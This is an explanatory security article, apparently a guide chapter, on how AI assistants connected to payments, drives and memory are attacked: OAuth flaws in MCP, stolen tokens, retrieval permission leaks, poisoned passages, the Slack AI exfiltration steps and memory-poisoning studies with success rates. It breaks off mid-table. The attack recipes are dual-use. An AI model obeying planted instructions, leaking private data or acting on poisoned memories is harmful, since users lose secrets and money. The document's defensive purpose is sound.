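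EconoTimes reports that Salt told the three companies about the flaws and that the companies asked not to be named. The announcement didn't say that anyone had exploited the flaws. It said attackers "could have" taken over accounts, which suggests that the companies have fixed the flaws, but EconoTimes mentions no confirmation. Ruth's firm can't find out whether its own payments company was the one in the study.

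### Earlier versions of the same mistakes

Salt Labs reported flaws in ChatGPT and its plugins in March 2024. Some plugins failed to check the redirect address, so a link could send a user's authorization code to an attacker. PluginLab, a framework for building plugins, issued authorization codes without checking who requested them, which could expose a user's private GitHub code through a plugin called AskTheCode. In ChatGPT itself, an attacker could send a user a link that completed a plugin installation the attacker had started. The vendors fixed these flaws. In 2023, Salt had found OAuth flaws at Grammarly, Vidio and Bukalapak, which were also fixed.

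*Back to the Future* (Luo, 2025) describes another set of one-click attacks, presented in 2024, on 24 major platforms for smart homes, voice assistants, workflow automation and LLM plugins. These platforms keep access tokens for their users. The attacks made a platform link a victim's account on another service to the wrong user.

Researchers had already found the reused-consent problem in MCP servers as well. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* traces several one-click takeovers, including one involving the payments company Square, to a client ID that an MCP server shared among all its users. Obsidian reported the flaws in July and August 2025, and the vendors had fixed them by late September.

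Yaniv Balmas of Salt Security says that MCP created no new OAuth flaw but "changed who gets to take part in the OAuth flow". That seems right, because a careless redirect check did less damage when every application requesting access belonged to a developer the service had on file.

### How MCP's authorization rules changed

MCP launched with no authorization rules. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) lists each revision since, and the two most recent changelogs, both titled *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2025, 2026), give the details.

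| Revision | What changed |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No rules; each builder decided |
| 26 March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | Clients must name the service an access token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain one meant for another service |
| 25 November 2025 | Client ID metadata documents recommended; clients can ask for more scope when a task needs it |
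| 28 July 2026 | Dynamic client registration deprecated; clients must check which server issued a code, if the response names it; credentials tied to the server that issued them |

A client ID metadata document lists an application's name and redirect addresses. The developer publishes it at a web address that serves as the client ID, and the authorization server fetches it from there. An attacker can still publish one on his own domain, but not on the domain of the company that makes Ruth's assistant. The payments company can therefore refuse any domain it doesn't recognise.

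The documents work less well for desktop applications, which usually receive the code at "localhost", meaning the user's own computer. A document can't show which program on that computer is listening. Fetching a document is also risky, because a stranger chooses the address that the authorization server visits and could pick one inside the company's private network.

The check on which server issued a code is meant to prevent mix-up attacks. An assistant may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them can try to make the assistant send him a code issued by a legitimate one. Under the July 2026 rules, an authorization server *should* include its name in its response, and the client *must* compare that name with the one it expected. If the server omits its name, the client can't make this check.

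Dynamic registration is deprecated, but services may keep it for compatibility. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) policy requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so the earliest possible removal is July 2027. The project's published guidance already requires an exact redirect match, separate consent for each application and protection against forged approvals. Each of the three flaws Salt described violates one of these requirements, so revising the rules again would do little unless somebody checks that servers follow them. Dhamsania suspects that servers built in MCP's first year still rely on assumptions the rules have since dropped.

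### Why a server may not pass an access token on

Suppose the payments company's MCP server needs a figure from the firm's bank. It already has the access token that Ruth's assistant sent with the question, and forwarding that token to the bank would save some programming. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this, so the MCP server has to get a separate access token from the bank's authorization server.

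For the shortcut to work, the bank would have to accept an access token issued for somebody else. A thief who stole a token from the payments company could then use it at the bank too. The bank's logs would show the wrong party making the request, which would make an investigation harder. If the MCP server's users could take the same token straight to the bank, they could also bypass the server's limits, such as a maximum number of requests.

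The Model Context Protocol (MCP) can require a client to request an access token for a particular audience, but only the server that receives the token can refuse one with the wrong audience. The server also has to store its own access tokens safely and check every request. MCP has had no sessions since July 2026, so a server that needs to remember something between requests, such as a half-finished payment, gives the client a reference number for it. If the server doesn't check that the number belongs to the person using it, anyone who guesses the number can continue another person's payment.

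Many services that plugins connect to don't support OAuth. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that users of those services have to give the MCP server an API key, a long-lived credential that often ends up in an unprotected configuration file. The rules about consent and audience don't apply to API keys.

### Access that users hand over

An attacker can also ask the user for access, without attacking the service's code. EvilTokens, a criminal service that opened in February 2026, sent people a short code and asked them to enter it on Microsoft's genuine page for signing in a new device. Victims entered the code, passed the usual second identity check, and thought they had confirmed a routine sign-in, but they had signed in the attacker's device. The Hacker News reports that EvilTokens compromised more than 340 organisations in five weeks.

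The attacker received a refresh token for the victim's mail, files, calendar and contacts. The token could remain valid for weeks or months, even if the victim changed their password. TechRadar's *Clicking 'Allow' on a Google and Microsoft permission screens* describes an FBI warning about a similar fraud, in which attackers register their own application with Google or Microsoft and send the target a link that appears to lead to a document. There too, the victim has to revoke the application's access, because changing the password doesn't end it.

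People who use several assistants approve each consent screen separately, so nobody ever approves the combined access. An employee might let a meeting summariser read her mail in March and a writing assistant open the shared drive in June.

### What stolen access tokens permit

A supplier that connects to many customers' accounts holds access tokens for all of them, so an attacker who breaks into the supplier can steal them all. The sales-software firm Salesloft owns Drift, a chat agent for company websites. Drift stored access tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data out of Salesforce between 8 and 18 August 2025. More than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

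Salesloft later said that the intruders had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the access tokens. Without having to trick Drift's model, they used the tokens to send requests to Salesforce that appeared to come from an application its customers had approved.

The intruders searched what they copied for more credentials, such as passwords and Amazon cloud keys, which customers often paste into support tickets. Cloudflare, a network company and one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the copying began.

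Drift's customers could have done little to protect the supplier's systems, but they could have given Drift a narrower scope. A chat agent that records sales enquiries has no obvious need to read old support tickets.

### Accounts that belong to software

Some access tokens belong to services rather than people. A cloud service usually runs under a service identity, an account with its own permissions, and any program inside the service can normally request that account's access token. Anyone who can run code there can therefore act with the service's permissions, which may be much broader than their own.

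In January 2026 the security firm XM Cyber reported two ways to take access tokens in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI applications. In one, a person allowed to update an agent could add a plugin containing their own code, run it, and take the access token of the agent's service identity. The token gave them access to the agent's stored conversations and memories. In the other, a person with a role meant only for viewing could open a command line on a machine running Ray, a system for spreading AI work across many computers, and take an access token that could be used to read and write stored data.

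Google replied that the service was working as intended. That is partly fair, because both attacks start with somebody who already has a role in the customer's project, and Google documents what its service identities can do. But the attacks are still privilege escalation in the ordinary sense, because an administrator who gives a contractor a viewing role doesn't expect the contractor to be able to change data. Rather than wait for a patch, customers can replace the default permissions with narrower ones and turn off command-line access to the machines.

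### What to check, in order

The first three checks test code that the payments company runs. The IT manager can ask the company for its test results or, with its permission, run the checks using a test account.

1. Exact redirect match. Start a connection with one extra character at the end of the redirect address. The server should refuse the request.
2. Consent per client. Connect one test application, then another from the same account. The second should bring up its own consent screen, with its own name and redirect address.
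3. Protected consent step. Submit an approval from a page on a different site, and try to display the consent page inside another page. Both should fail.
4. Narrow scope and audience. Compare the scope Ruth is asked to approve with the functions the firm actually wants. Then send the access token to a different test server, which should reject it.
5. Short life. Ask how long access tokens and refresh tokens last. Some services check an access token without contacting the server that issued it, so they may accept a revoked one until it expires.
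6. Revocation. Disconnect the test application and confirm that its access token and refresh token both stop working. Record who can do this for every employee at once, because the firm will need that person during a breach.

Suppose the connection passes every check except the one on scope, because the payments company offers a single scope for both viewing and refunding payments. Ruth only wants to know who is late with the rent, and she can download that list herself once a month. The firm should probably leave the assistant unconnected until the company offers a view-only scope.

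## How document retrievers expose or plant information

The payments company checks Ruth's access token every time her assistant asks about a payment, and the shared drive makes a similar check when Ruth opens a file. But when the assistant searches the drive, it searches copies that the retriever made earlier. The drive's permissions don't protect those copies unless the builder carried the permissions over. The copies also include any text that outsiders got onto the drive.

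### From files to passages

An indexing program splits the drive's files into passages in advance, and a model called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, also called a vector. The program stores the vector in an index with the passage's text and file name. When Ruth asks a question, the retriever scores each passage by its similarity to the question and copies the highest-scoring ones into the context window, up to a fixed number.

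One common score is the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and a passage's is (0.6, 0.8), the score is

*0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96*

A passage at (1, 0) scores 0.80 and ranks lower. Permissions play no part in this arithmetic.

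### Where permissions get lost

The indexing program has to read every file, so it usually runs under a service account that can open them all. If the program doesn't record who may read each passage, or if searches later run under the same account, users search with that account's permissions and can retrieve passages they aren't allowed to read.

Even an index that records permissions holds only a copy of them, which can go out of date. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured a similar delay with document contents in Microsoft 365 Copilot by repeating a question until the answer changed. After they deleted a genuine document, Copilot continued to use its contents for about 164 seconds. When they removed the text but kept the file, the delay was about 183 seconds.

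The researchers point out that even a three-minute delay could expose a confidential file that somebody shares by mistake and withdraws before anyone opens it. If the indexing program reads the file in between, its contents can still appear in an answer. This case is an inference, because the researchers timed deletions rather than withdrawn permissions. They report no fix, and note that updating an index in real time uses computing power and slows answers. A product that rebuilds its index every night could have a much longer delay.

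Caches can also bypass permissions. If the application saves the answer to a common question and reuses it, another employee may get an answer written for a director. Logs often keep the whole context window, so anyone who can read the logs can read the retrieved passages. A plugin can also expose the index. SC Media's *LLM plugin vulnerabilities highlight growing threat to AI ecosystems* describes a plugin that accepts the database's connection details from the model without checking them, which could give an attacker another customer's embeddings.

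### One question, eight passages

Suppose Ruth asks how much the firm has agreed to spend on the Mill Street boiler this year. The index holds eight passages that mention the boiler or the building, and she has permission to read five of them. The retriever can return up to three passages. These figures are invented.

| Passage | Score | Owner | May Ruth read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Plan to sell Mill Street instead of replacing the boiler | 0.91 | Directors | No |
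| B. Boiler service contract, £480 | 0.88 | Maintenance | Yes |
| C. Settlement offer to a tenant left without heating | 0.86 | Solicitor | No |
| D. Order for a new pump, £650 | 0.83 | Maintenance | Yes |
| E. Order for a flue repair, £900 | 0.79 | Maintenance | Yes |
| F. Caretaker's overtime during the boiler failure | 0.74 | Payroll | No |
| G. Boiler manual | 0.66 | Maintenance | Yes |
| H. Mill Street cleaning rota | 0.52 | Property team | Yes |

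The right answer is £2,030, which needs passages B, D and E. Whether Ruth gets it depends on when the application applies her permissions.

| Permission filter | What the model reads | Confidential passages exposed | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | 2 | £480, perhaps with news of the sale |
| After ranking | B | 0 | £480 |
| Before ranking | B, D, E | 0 | £2,030 |

Filtering after ranking protects the secrets but leaves two slots empty, and Ruth can't tell that her answer is £1,550 short. Builders often compensate by fetching extra passages. If the retriever takes the top six and then filters them, the model receives B, D and E. But this would fail if the directors had written ten papers about the sale, since those could fill all six places.

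Filtering before ranking avoids the problem because Ruth's search never includes passages she can't read. Some index software gets slower or misses good matches when a filter excludes most of the collection, but that is unlikely to matter for a firm the size of Calder & Finch.

Some applications let the model read all the passages, then tell it to withhold the confidential ones or check its reply before Ruth sees it. This is the weakest arrangement. A manipulated model can put confidential text into a plugin call, which a check on the reply won't catch. Even a model that follows its instructions can hint at a sale of Mill Street by refusing to discuss it.

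### Overshared files and failed controls

If Ruth's assistant quotes the payroll file, the IT manager should first ask her to open that file herself. If she can, the file is overshared. Perhaps somebody gave the whole firm access to its folder in 2019, and nobody noticed because the folder was never visited. The retriever has made the file easy to find, and the permission filter, though working correctly, won't block it because Ruth has access. The IT manager can fix this by correcting the sharing settings or leaving the folder out of the index.

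If the drive denies Ruth access to the file, access control has failed. The retriever has shown her text that the firm's settings block her from seeing, and it may be doing the same for everyone else. The firm should turn off the drive search until somebody fixes the fault, because tidying up folders won't help.

Companies can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy that keeps Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing anything with that label. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was using labelled emails anyway. In a notice on 3 February, Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders didn't appear to be affected.

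Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). That description is fair but incomplete. The user had written the emails, but a company that sets such a policy wants to keep certain text away from the assistant, whoever is asking. Once the text is in the context window, an injection in another message can try to send it out. Microsoft told the BBC that it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers, according to the news portal GMX.

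Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages end up in Sent Items, so testing that folder before release seems an obvious step. It also asked whether the error had always existed or came with a later change. After the fix reached its account, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to a made-up project but couldn't disclose the contents. The reply withheld the email's text but revealed that the email existed.

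For overshared SharePoint sites, the same article recommends Restricted Content Discovery, a setting included with Copilot licences that hides chosen sites from Copilot. It works even if the sharing settings are wrong, but staff can no longer use Copilot for anything on those sites.

### Passages written to rank and persuade

Permission filters control who reads a passage. They do nothing about a false passage that Ruth is allowed to read.

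Suppose the roofing company wants the model to recommend it whenever anyone at Calder & Finch asks whom to call about a leaking roof. Its brochure is already on the drive, but a passage in it must score highly enough to be retrieved and then lead the model to name the company. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and they write a separate piece of text for each.

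*planted passage = text that ranks + text that persuades*

To plant a false answer, an attacker can write a document in two parts, one that persuades the model and one that makes the document rank highly in retrieval. The attacker first gives a language model the question and the false answer, asks for about 30 words that would lead to that answer, and tests the result. If the test fails, the attacker tries again. GPT-4 needed between one and three tries on average. The ranking part is the question itself, placed in front of the persuasive text, because no other text is closer in meaning to the question. An attacker who can inspect the encoder can refine this part further, but doing so made little difference in most of the tests.

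The experiments used 100 questions for each of three collections, which ranged from 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts, and planted five passages per question. The results for Google's PaLM 2 show why the attack needs both parts.

| What the attacker planted | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| The persuasive text alone | 69% | 100% | 57% |
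| An instruction to give the false answer | 62% | 93% | 71% |
| The question and the persuasive text | 97% | 99% | 91% |

The third row is an ordinary prompt injection that includes the question to help it rank. In these tests, false facts worked better than an instruction. They are also harder to detect, because a passage that names the wrong roofer contains no command for a detector to find or for a well-trained model to ignore.

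But these rates were measured under conditions that favoured the attacker. The retriever returned five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model often read only planted text. When Zou and colleagues increased the number of retrieved passages to 50, the rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduces the attacker's advantage by allowing only one planted text per question, and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

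The models in the 2024 tests are also old, and a newer one may be less likely to rely on a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. That would help little at Calder & Finch, because no model learned in training which roofer the firm uses. Only the other passages in the context window can contradict the brochure.

Zou and colleagues tried several simple defences. Rewording the question before searching lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions. Deleting duplicate texts changed nothing, because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently. Searching for unnatural writing failed because the planted passages read like normal prose. Retrieving 50 passages helped most, but it requires more computation for every answer, and the attacker can respond by planting more passages.

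Ordinary quality checks would probably also miss the attack. When the researchers asked 1,000 unrelated questions, the passages built by adding the question were retrieved for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

### Instructions in shared files and channels

An attacker who can't predict the exact question can plant an instruction instead. RoyChowdhury and colleagues considered a dishonest employee who saves a false sales report where coworkers can find it. The report alone achieved little because Copilot presented its figures beside the genuine ones and linked to both documents, so a manager would have noticed the conflict.

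The researchers then added a sentence claiming that the false report overrode all other documents, and Copilot stopped mentioning the genuine one. A second sentence, which gave privacy as the reason, stopped Copilot from citing the false report. A third declared the contents confidential, and Copilot refused to answer questions about those sales, even though the genuine report was still available.

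The first attack took effect after 74 seconds with one planted document alongside 100 genuine ones on the subject, and after 336 seconds with five alongside 500. The researchers reported no success rate, so the paper shows that the attacks were possible in 2024 but not how reliable they were. They also warn that the false figures can remain after the attacker deletes the planted file, because the retriever will index Copilot's answer too if the manager saves it as a new report.

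In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor showed that a planted message could also get private data out. Slack AI answers questions about a company's Slack messages, including those in the user's private channels and those in any public channel, even one the user has never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes the attack in these steps:

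1. A developer saves an API key in a private channel.
2. The attacker, who has an account in the same workspace, creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there.
3. The developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search retrieves both messages, because the developer may read both.
4. Slack AI follows the instruction and shows what looks like an error message, with a link for signing in again. The link's address contains the key.
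5. The developer clicks, and the attacker reads the key in the server's log.

The attacker never had access to the private channel, and even a perfect permission filter would not have stopped the attack. It worked because Slack AI put the attacker's message and a private one in the same context window. The victim would also have struggled to find the cause, because Slack AI cited only the private channel and the attacker's message wasn't on the first page of search results.

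PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on 14 August. Five days later Slack called the evidence insufficient and said that every workspace member can search public channels by design. Public channels do work that way, but the leaked key was in a private one. After PromptArmor published its findings, Slack (2024) described the circumstances as "very limited and specific" and announced that it had deployed a patch on 20 August and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

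On the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI also began to use uploaded files. PromptArmor thought a PDF with hidden instructions was highly likely to work the same way, in which case the attacker would no longer need an account. It had finished testing before the change and didn't try this.

### Firewalls that read the model's activations

Some researchers detect attacks by examining a model's activations, the internal numbers it produces as it processes text, instead of the text itself. *RevPRAG* (2024) uses activations to detect answers based on poisoned passages. *ControlNet* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a broader "AI firewall" that looks for unusual patterns, then steers the model away from a harmful reply.

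In one example, a hospital doctor asks for the hospital's 2024 income. The assistant answers from the financial records without the ControlNet firewall but refuses with it. The researchers tested ControlNet with three open models (Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral) on four datasets. One dataset came from work with local hospitals and contains more than 20,000 samples across four staff roles.

ControlNet scored above 0.909 on AUROC. A score of 0.909 means that, given a random malicious query and a random harmless one, the detector rates the malicious one as more suspicious about 91% of the time. Precision fell by less than 0.03 and recall by less than 0.09, on scales from 0 to 1. Yao and colleagues call these drops minimal, but the drop in recall could matter to a business that relies on complete answers.

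ControlNet seems the wrong tool for the doctor's question. If the index records that only finance staff may read the accounts, a filter applied before ranking will always exclude them, while a detector will sometimes be wrong. ControlNet makes more sense against planted passages, which permissions can't identify. But a buyer should still ask whether the attackers in its tests could adapt to it, since injection detectors with good published scores did badly once attackers could adapt to them. To use ControlNet, the firm also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models as an online service don't normally provide.

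### Testing with marked files

An IT manager can find most permission faults with a few harmless files, each containing an invented word that appears nowhere else on the drive. They can save one where only the directors can open it, then ask about it from an ordinary test account. They should look for the word in the logged context window as well as the reply, because the model may have read the passage without mentioning it.

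The tester gives the test account access to a second file, waits until the assistant can find it, then withdraws the access and repeats the question until the file's test word no longer appears in the answers. This measures how long his own index takes to reflect the change. He repeats the test with a third file, deleting it instead of withdrawing access. To test the cache, he asks a question from a director's account and then repeats it, word for word, from the ordinary account. If the firm uses confidentiality labels, he also puts a labelled message in every mail folder, including Sent Items and Drafts.

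To test for planted text, he saves a document with a false but harmless fact, such as the wrong day for the bin collection, alongside a genuine one with the right day. A good assistant will report both days and name the file each came from. If it repeats only the false one, the firm can move outsiders' files into a separate index that the assistant searches only on request. Ruth would then have to ask specifically for contractors' brochures, and she would know that the results were what contractors say about themselves.

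## How planted memories steer later sessions

If the roofing company's brochure misleads the assistant, the IT manager can delete it from the shared drive, and the assistant will stop using it once the retriever's index is updated. But deleting the roofer's email doesn't remove the false note about his account number, because the note is a separate copy. The note doesn't record that the roofer wrote it, so the application later supplies it as a fact about Ruth.

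Memory poisoning depends on text from an untrusted source being stored and later retrieved as the application's own knowledge. The attacker needs only one successful write to memory, whereas an ordinary injection has to be in the context window every time it works.

### How applications write and recall memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways agents write to long-term memory, all of which outsiders can use.

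| What starts the write | Who chooses the wording | How an outsider can use it |
|---|---|---|
| A request to remember something | Whoever made the request | Put the same request in an email or web page |
| A standing instruction to save useful information | The model | Supply a document or plugin result that looks useful |
| An automatic summary, when the context window fills up or the session ends | The model | Repeat a claim until the summary keeps it |
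| The end of a task, when the agent writes a reusable procedure to a file | The model | Add a step to the task |

Procedures are the most dangerous memories to poison because the agent carries them out. Some agents also revise a procedure after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as correct, so a planted step can become harder to remove over time.

Applications also differ in how they recall what they saved. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw, another agent, searches its memory only when the model calls a search function. Other applications automatically search memory for text close in meaning to each question, as a document retriever does. The HERMES design makes the model more likely to obey a planted note, because developers train models to obey text in the system prompt.

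### Writing, recall and action

A planted note does harm only if the application saves it, a later session recalls it, and the model acts on it. Suppose the roofer emails 100 firms with assistants like Ruth's, and 60 of the assistants save the note. If half of those recall it when somebody asks about a payment, and 40% of those 30 act on it, 12 assistants give out the false account number.

*0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.12*

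Three researchers could study this attack and correctly report three different success rates: 60% for saving the note, 40% for tests that start with the note already in the context window, and 12% for the whole attack, starting from the first email. A buyer who compared these figures might think the first researcher had found an attack five times as dangerous as the third. Multiplying the rates for each stage gives the overall rate only if each one counts just the cases that passed the stage before.

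### What the studies measured

An attack is easiest to start when many users share the same memory. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called MINJA on agents that save each question with the reasoning that answered it, then retrieve similar past examples to guide new answers. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions and read the replies. In the medical example, the attacker wants the agent to return another patient's prescription when a user asks about a particular patient.

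1. He asks an ordinary question about the first patient and adds an explanation of why the agent should look under the second.
2. The agent repeats the explanation in its reasoning, and the application saves the exchange.
3. He repeats the question with less of the explanation each time, while the agent keeps producing the same false reasoning. Eventually the saved question looks like anybody else's.
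4. When the victim asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these examples and reasons in the same way.

Across medical, shopping and general question-answering agents, the false records reached memory 98.2% of the time and produced the attacker's reasoning 76.8% of the time. The agents decide what to save partly based on the user's feedback, so the attacker can approve his own entries. Ruth's notes are hers alone, so an outsider would first have to take over her account. That would change if Calder & Finch gave its staff a shared memory.

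*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that plants a memory with a single message. The message combines text that ranks highly for a whole topic, such as health, with a short string that makes the model give a fixed reply. Attacks that poison document retrievers use a similar two-part method, but a memory keeps growing, and the planted entry may appear anywhere in a long context window. The researchers therefore tuned the string against many different surrounding texts. To do this they used the model's internals, which an outsider can access only if the model is openly available.

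Tian and colleagues assumed that the application saves every exchange, so their figures don't account for planted entries that are never saved. With a memory system called MemoryOS and a small Qwen model, the application recalled the planted entry 46.5% of the time. When it did, the model gave the fixed reply 76.6% of the time, for a combined rate of 35.6%. With another system, MemGPT, the combined rate was 18.1%. Recall fell as other conversations accumulated, from 61.4% for the first question on the topic to 35.4% over the first 50. The fixed reply was an insult, so the experiment shows that a planted memory can control what the model says, but not that it can control the model's plugins.

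An attacker can plant text in an assistant's memory without ever talking to it, by publishing a web page and waiting for the assistant to visit. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to keep the planted text in use. For agents that keep only their most recent history, the text included an instruction to revisit the attacker's page at every step, which brought in a new copy before the old one dropped out. For agents that search a large memory, the attacker surrounded the planted instruction with sentences on many common subjects so that unrelated questions would retrieve it.

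The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. Agents that stored their history word for word carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of later, unrelated tasks. But each agent with a searchable memory had first gone through 300 tasks designed to lead it to the malicious page, while an assistant in ordinary use might visit such a page only once.

Dash and colleagues separately measured whether agents saved planted text to memory and whether it affected later sessions. Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 cases in which the planted text appears in a document, email, web page or plugin result. They ran it on OpenClaw and HERMES with the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "acted on" is the share of saved entries that affected a later session.

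| Planted text | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: acted on | HERMES: saved | HERMES: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct request to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A request that takes effect when the user next agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated until the summary keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact that looks useful | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
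| A false record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| An extra step in a saved procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The study's average "attack success rate" of 50.46% covers only the writing stage. Multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the results gives an end-to-end rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Since both agents ran on the same model, the gap must come from the software around it. HERMES saves more freely and gives the model everything it has saved.

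Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested whether a model that saves a malicious rule will also obey it. In the first session, the assistant searched a small document collection for compliance rules and saved what it found, including a false rule to copy all outgoing mail to an outside auditor. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked in a fourth for a draft of a status email. The software wiped the conversation between sessions, and the mail plugin was simulated. The setup greatly favored the attacker because the user had asked the assistant to save rules and two of the three documents in the collection were malicious.

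Of 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, seven sent mail to the false auditor in at least nine runs out of ten, and eleven more did so less often. GPT-5.4 saved the rule in all 40 runs but never obeyed it. Leong checked the logs and found that it had sent no mail at all, so the result wasn't evidence of resistance. In a follow-up, the user supplied the content and asked the assistant to send the email. GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in five of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in six of 20.

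For GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku, the wording of the saved note seemed to affect whether mail went to the attacker. It did in 11 of the 17 runs where the note was a plain instruction, and in none of the 23 where the note included a request for verification or a warning, or didn't mention the address. Three of Anthropic's larger models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, saved the address in a few runs, but only inside a security warning.

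These results, from October 2026, replace earlier ones that a bug in the memory plugin had invalidated. The plugin had saved a label instead of the rule itself, so GPT-5.1 appeared to resist the attack in all ten runs, but it failed in all ten after the bug was fixed.

| Study | Attacker's access | Writing | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | A user account on an agent with shared memory | 98.2% | 76.8% |
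| Tian and colleagues | One message, and the model's internals | Assumed | 35.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | A web page the agent visits | Not separated | About 77%, with history stored word for word |
| Dash and colleagues | Any outside content the agent reads | 50.46% | 41.05% of saved entries |
| Leong | Two documents in a collection of three | None to all runs, depending on the model | None to all runs, depending on the model |

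### Where the findings conflict

The evidence is mixed on whether summarising protects a memory. Yang and colleagues found that the attack's success rate dropped from about 77% to about 12% when the agent stored its reflections on a session, and to between 3% and 15% when it stored refined lessons. Dash and colleagues found that the automatic summary was the attacker's best way into HERMES. The results probably differ because Yang's planted text was a long set of instructions, much of which a summary would discard as noise, while Dash's was a short claim repeated often enough to look important. Summarising is therefore not a reliable way to clean a memory, because an attacker can write text designed to be kept in the summary.

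The two studies also differ on whether plain language is enough. Tian and colleagues found that ordinary written instructions never produced their target reply, and only the tuned string did. In Leong's tests, a false compliance rule in ordinary office prose worked. An insult is not a normal answer to a health question, so something has to force it, but copying an auditor into an email looks like part of the job. The roofer's note is closer to the compliance rule, and he could write it without access to anyone's model.

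Newer models are not consistently safer. GPT-5 sent mail to the attacker in one run out of ten, GPT-5.1 in all ten and GPT-5.2 in five. Ten runs per model are too few to rank models with similar scores, but the jump from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is too large to attribute to chance.

### Cases in real products

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who wrote *Trust No AI*, showed that a web page or document could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user. He then used a planted memory to make ChatGPT's Mac application send the user's later conversations to his server. OpenAI blocked these transfers in September 2024, but outside content could still add memories.

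The security firm Radware later combined planted memories with a new way to get data out, in an attack it called ZombieAgent (separate from the similarly named paper). After ShadowLeak, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a web address. Radware got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each character, which ChatGPT opened in the order that spelled out the data. The planted memory kept the leak going in later chats. OpenAI fixed this in December 2025.

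In 2026 Cisco reported MemoryTrap, an attack on the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code keeps its memory in ordinary files on the developer's computer. Any program that can edit those files can plant text there without getting the model to save it, so a firm should protect them as carefully as the agent's other settings.

As of November 2026, attackers did not appear to use memory poisoning widely. Dash and colleagues cite incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but don't say whether criminals or researchers were behind them. Victims would find such an attack hard to trace because the harm can come weeks after the email that caused it. Criminals may also have little need for memory poisoning while simpler attacks still work.

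### Asking before writing

The application can ask Ruth to confirm each note before saving it. This check is easy to build and works against false facts as well as planted instructions, but it depends on her reading what she approves, and none of the studies measured how often people do.

The confirmation should be a button that the application's own code displays, with the full text of the note and its source. A "yes" typed in the chat isn't safe, because one attack in MPBench plants a request that takes effect when the user next agrees to something. That attack had the highest writing rate of any attack on OpenClaw.

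### Screening the text

False facts planted in memory, like those in planted documents, contain few signs that a detector can find. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a content filter refused none of 360 poisoned memories. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tried caught 84% of planted texts with obvious signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those without. Retraining it on memory attacks didn't help.

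Tian and colleagues tested filters on recalled entries. Three common detectors lowered the attack's combined success rate from 35.6% to between 26.7% and 29.8%. A filter that measures how unusual the text looks stopped the attack completely, but it also blocked 71.8% of legitimate entries.

Larger models may be better judges. In Leong's tests, two small models used as judges never flagged the false compliance rule, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it in all 50 trials and made no mistakes in 50 trials with harmless documents. All the malicious trials used the same document, so the result is weak evidence of how these judges would handle a different one.

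Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the drawbacks of defences when nobody is attacking. The test agent read five long conversations and answered 255 questions about them, three times for each defence.

| Defence | Extra text tokens | Legitimate material blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A list of suspicious phrases | 0% | None |
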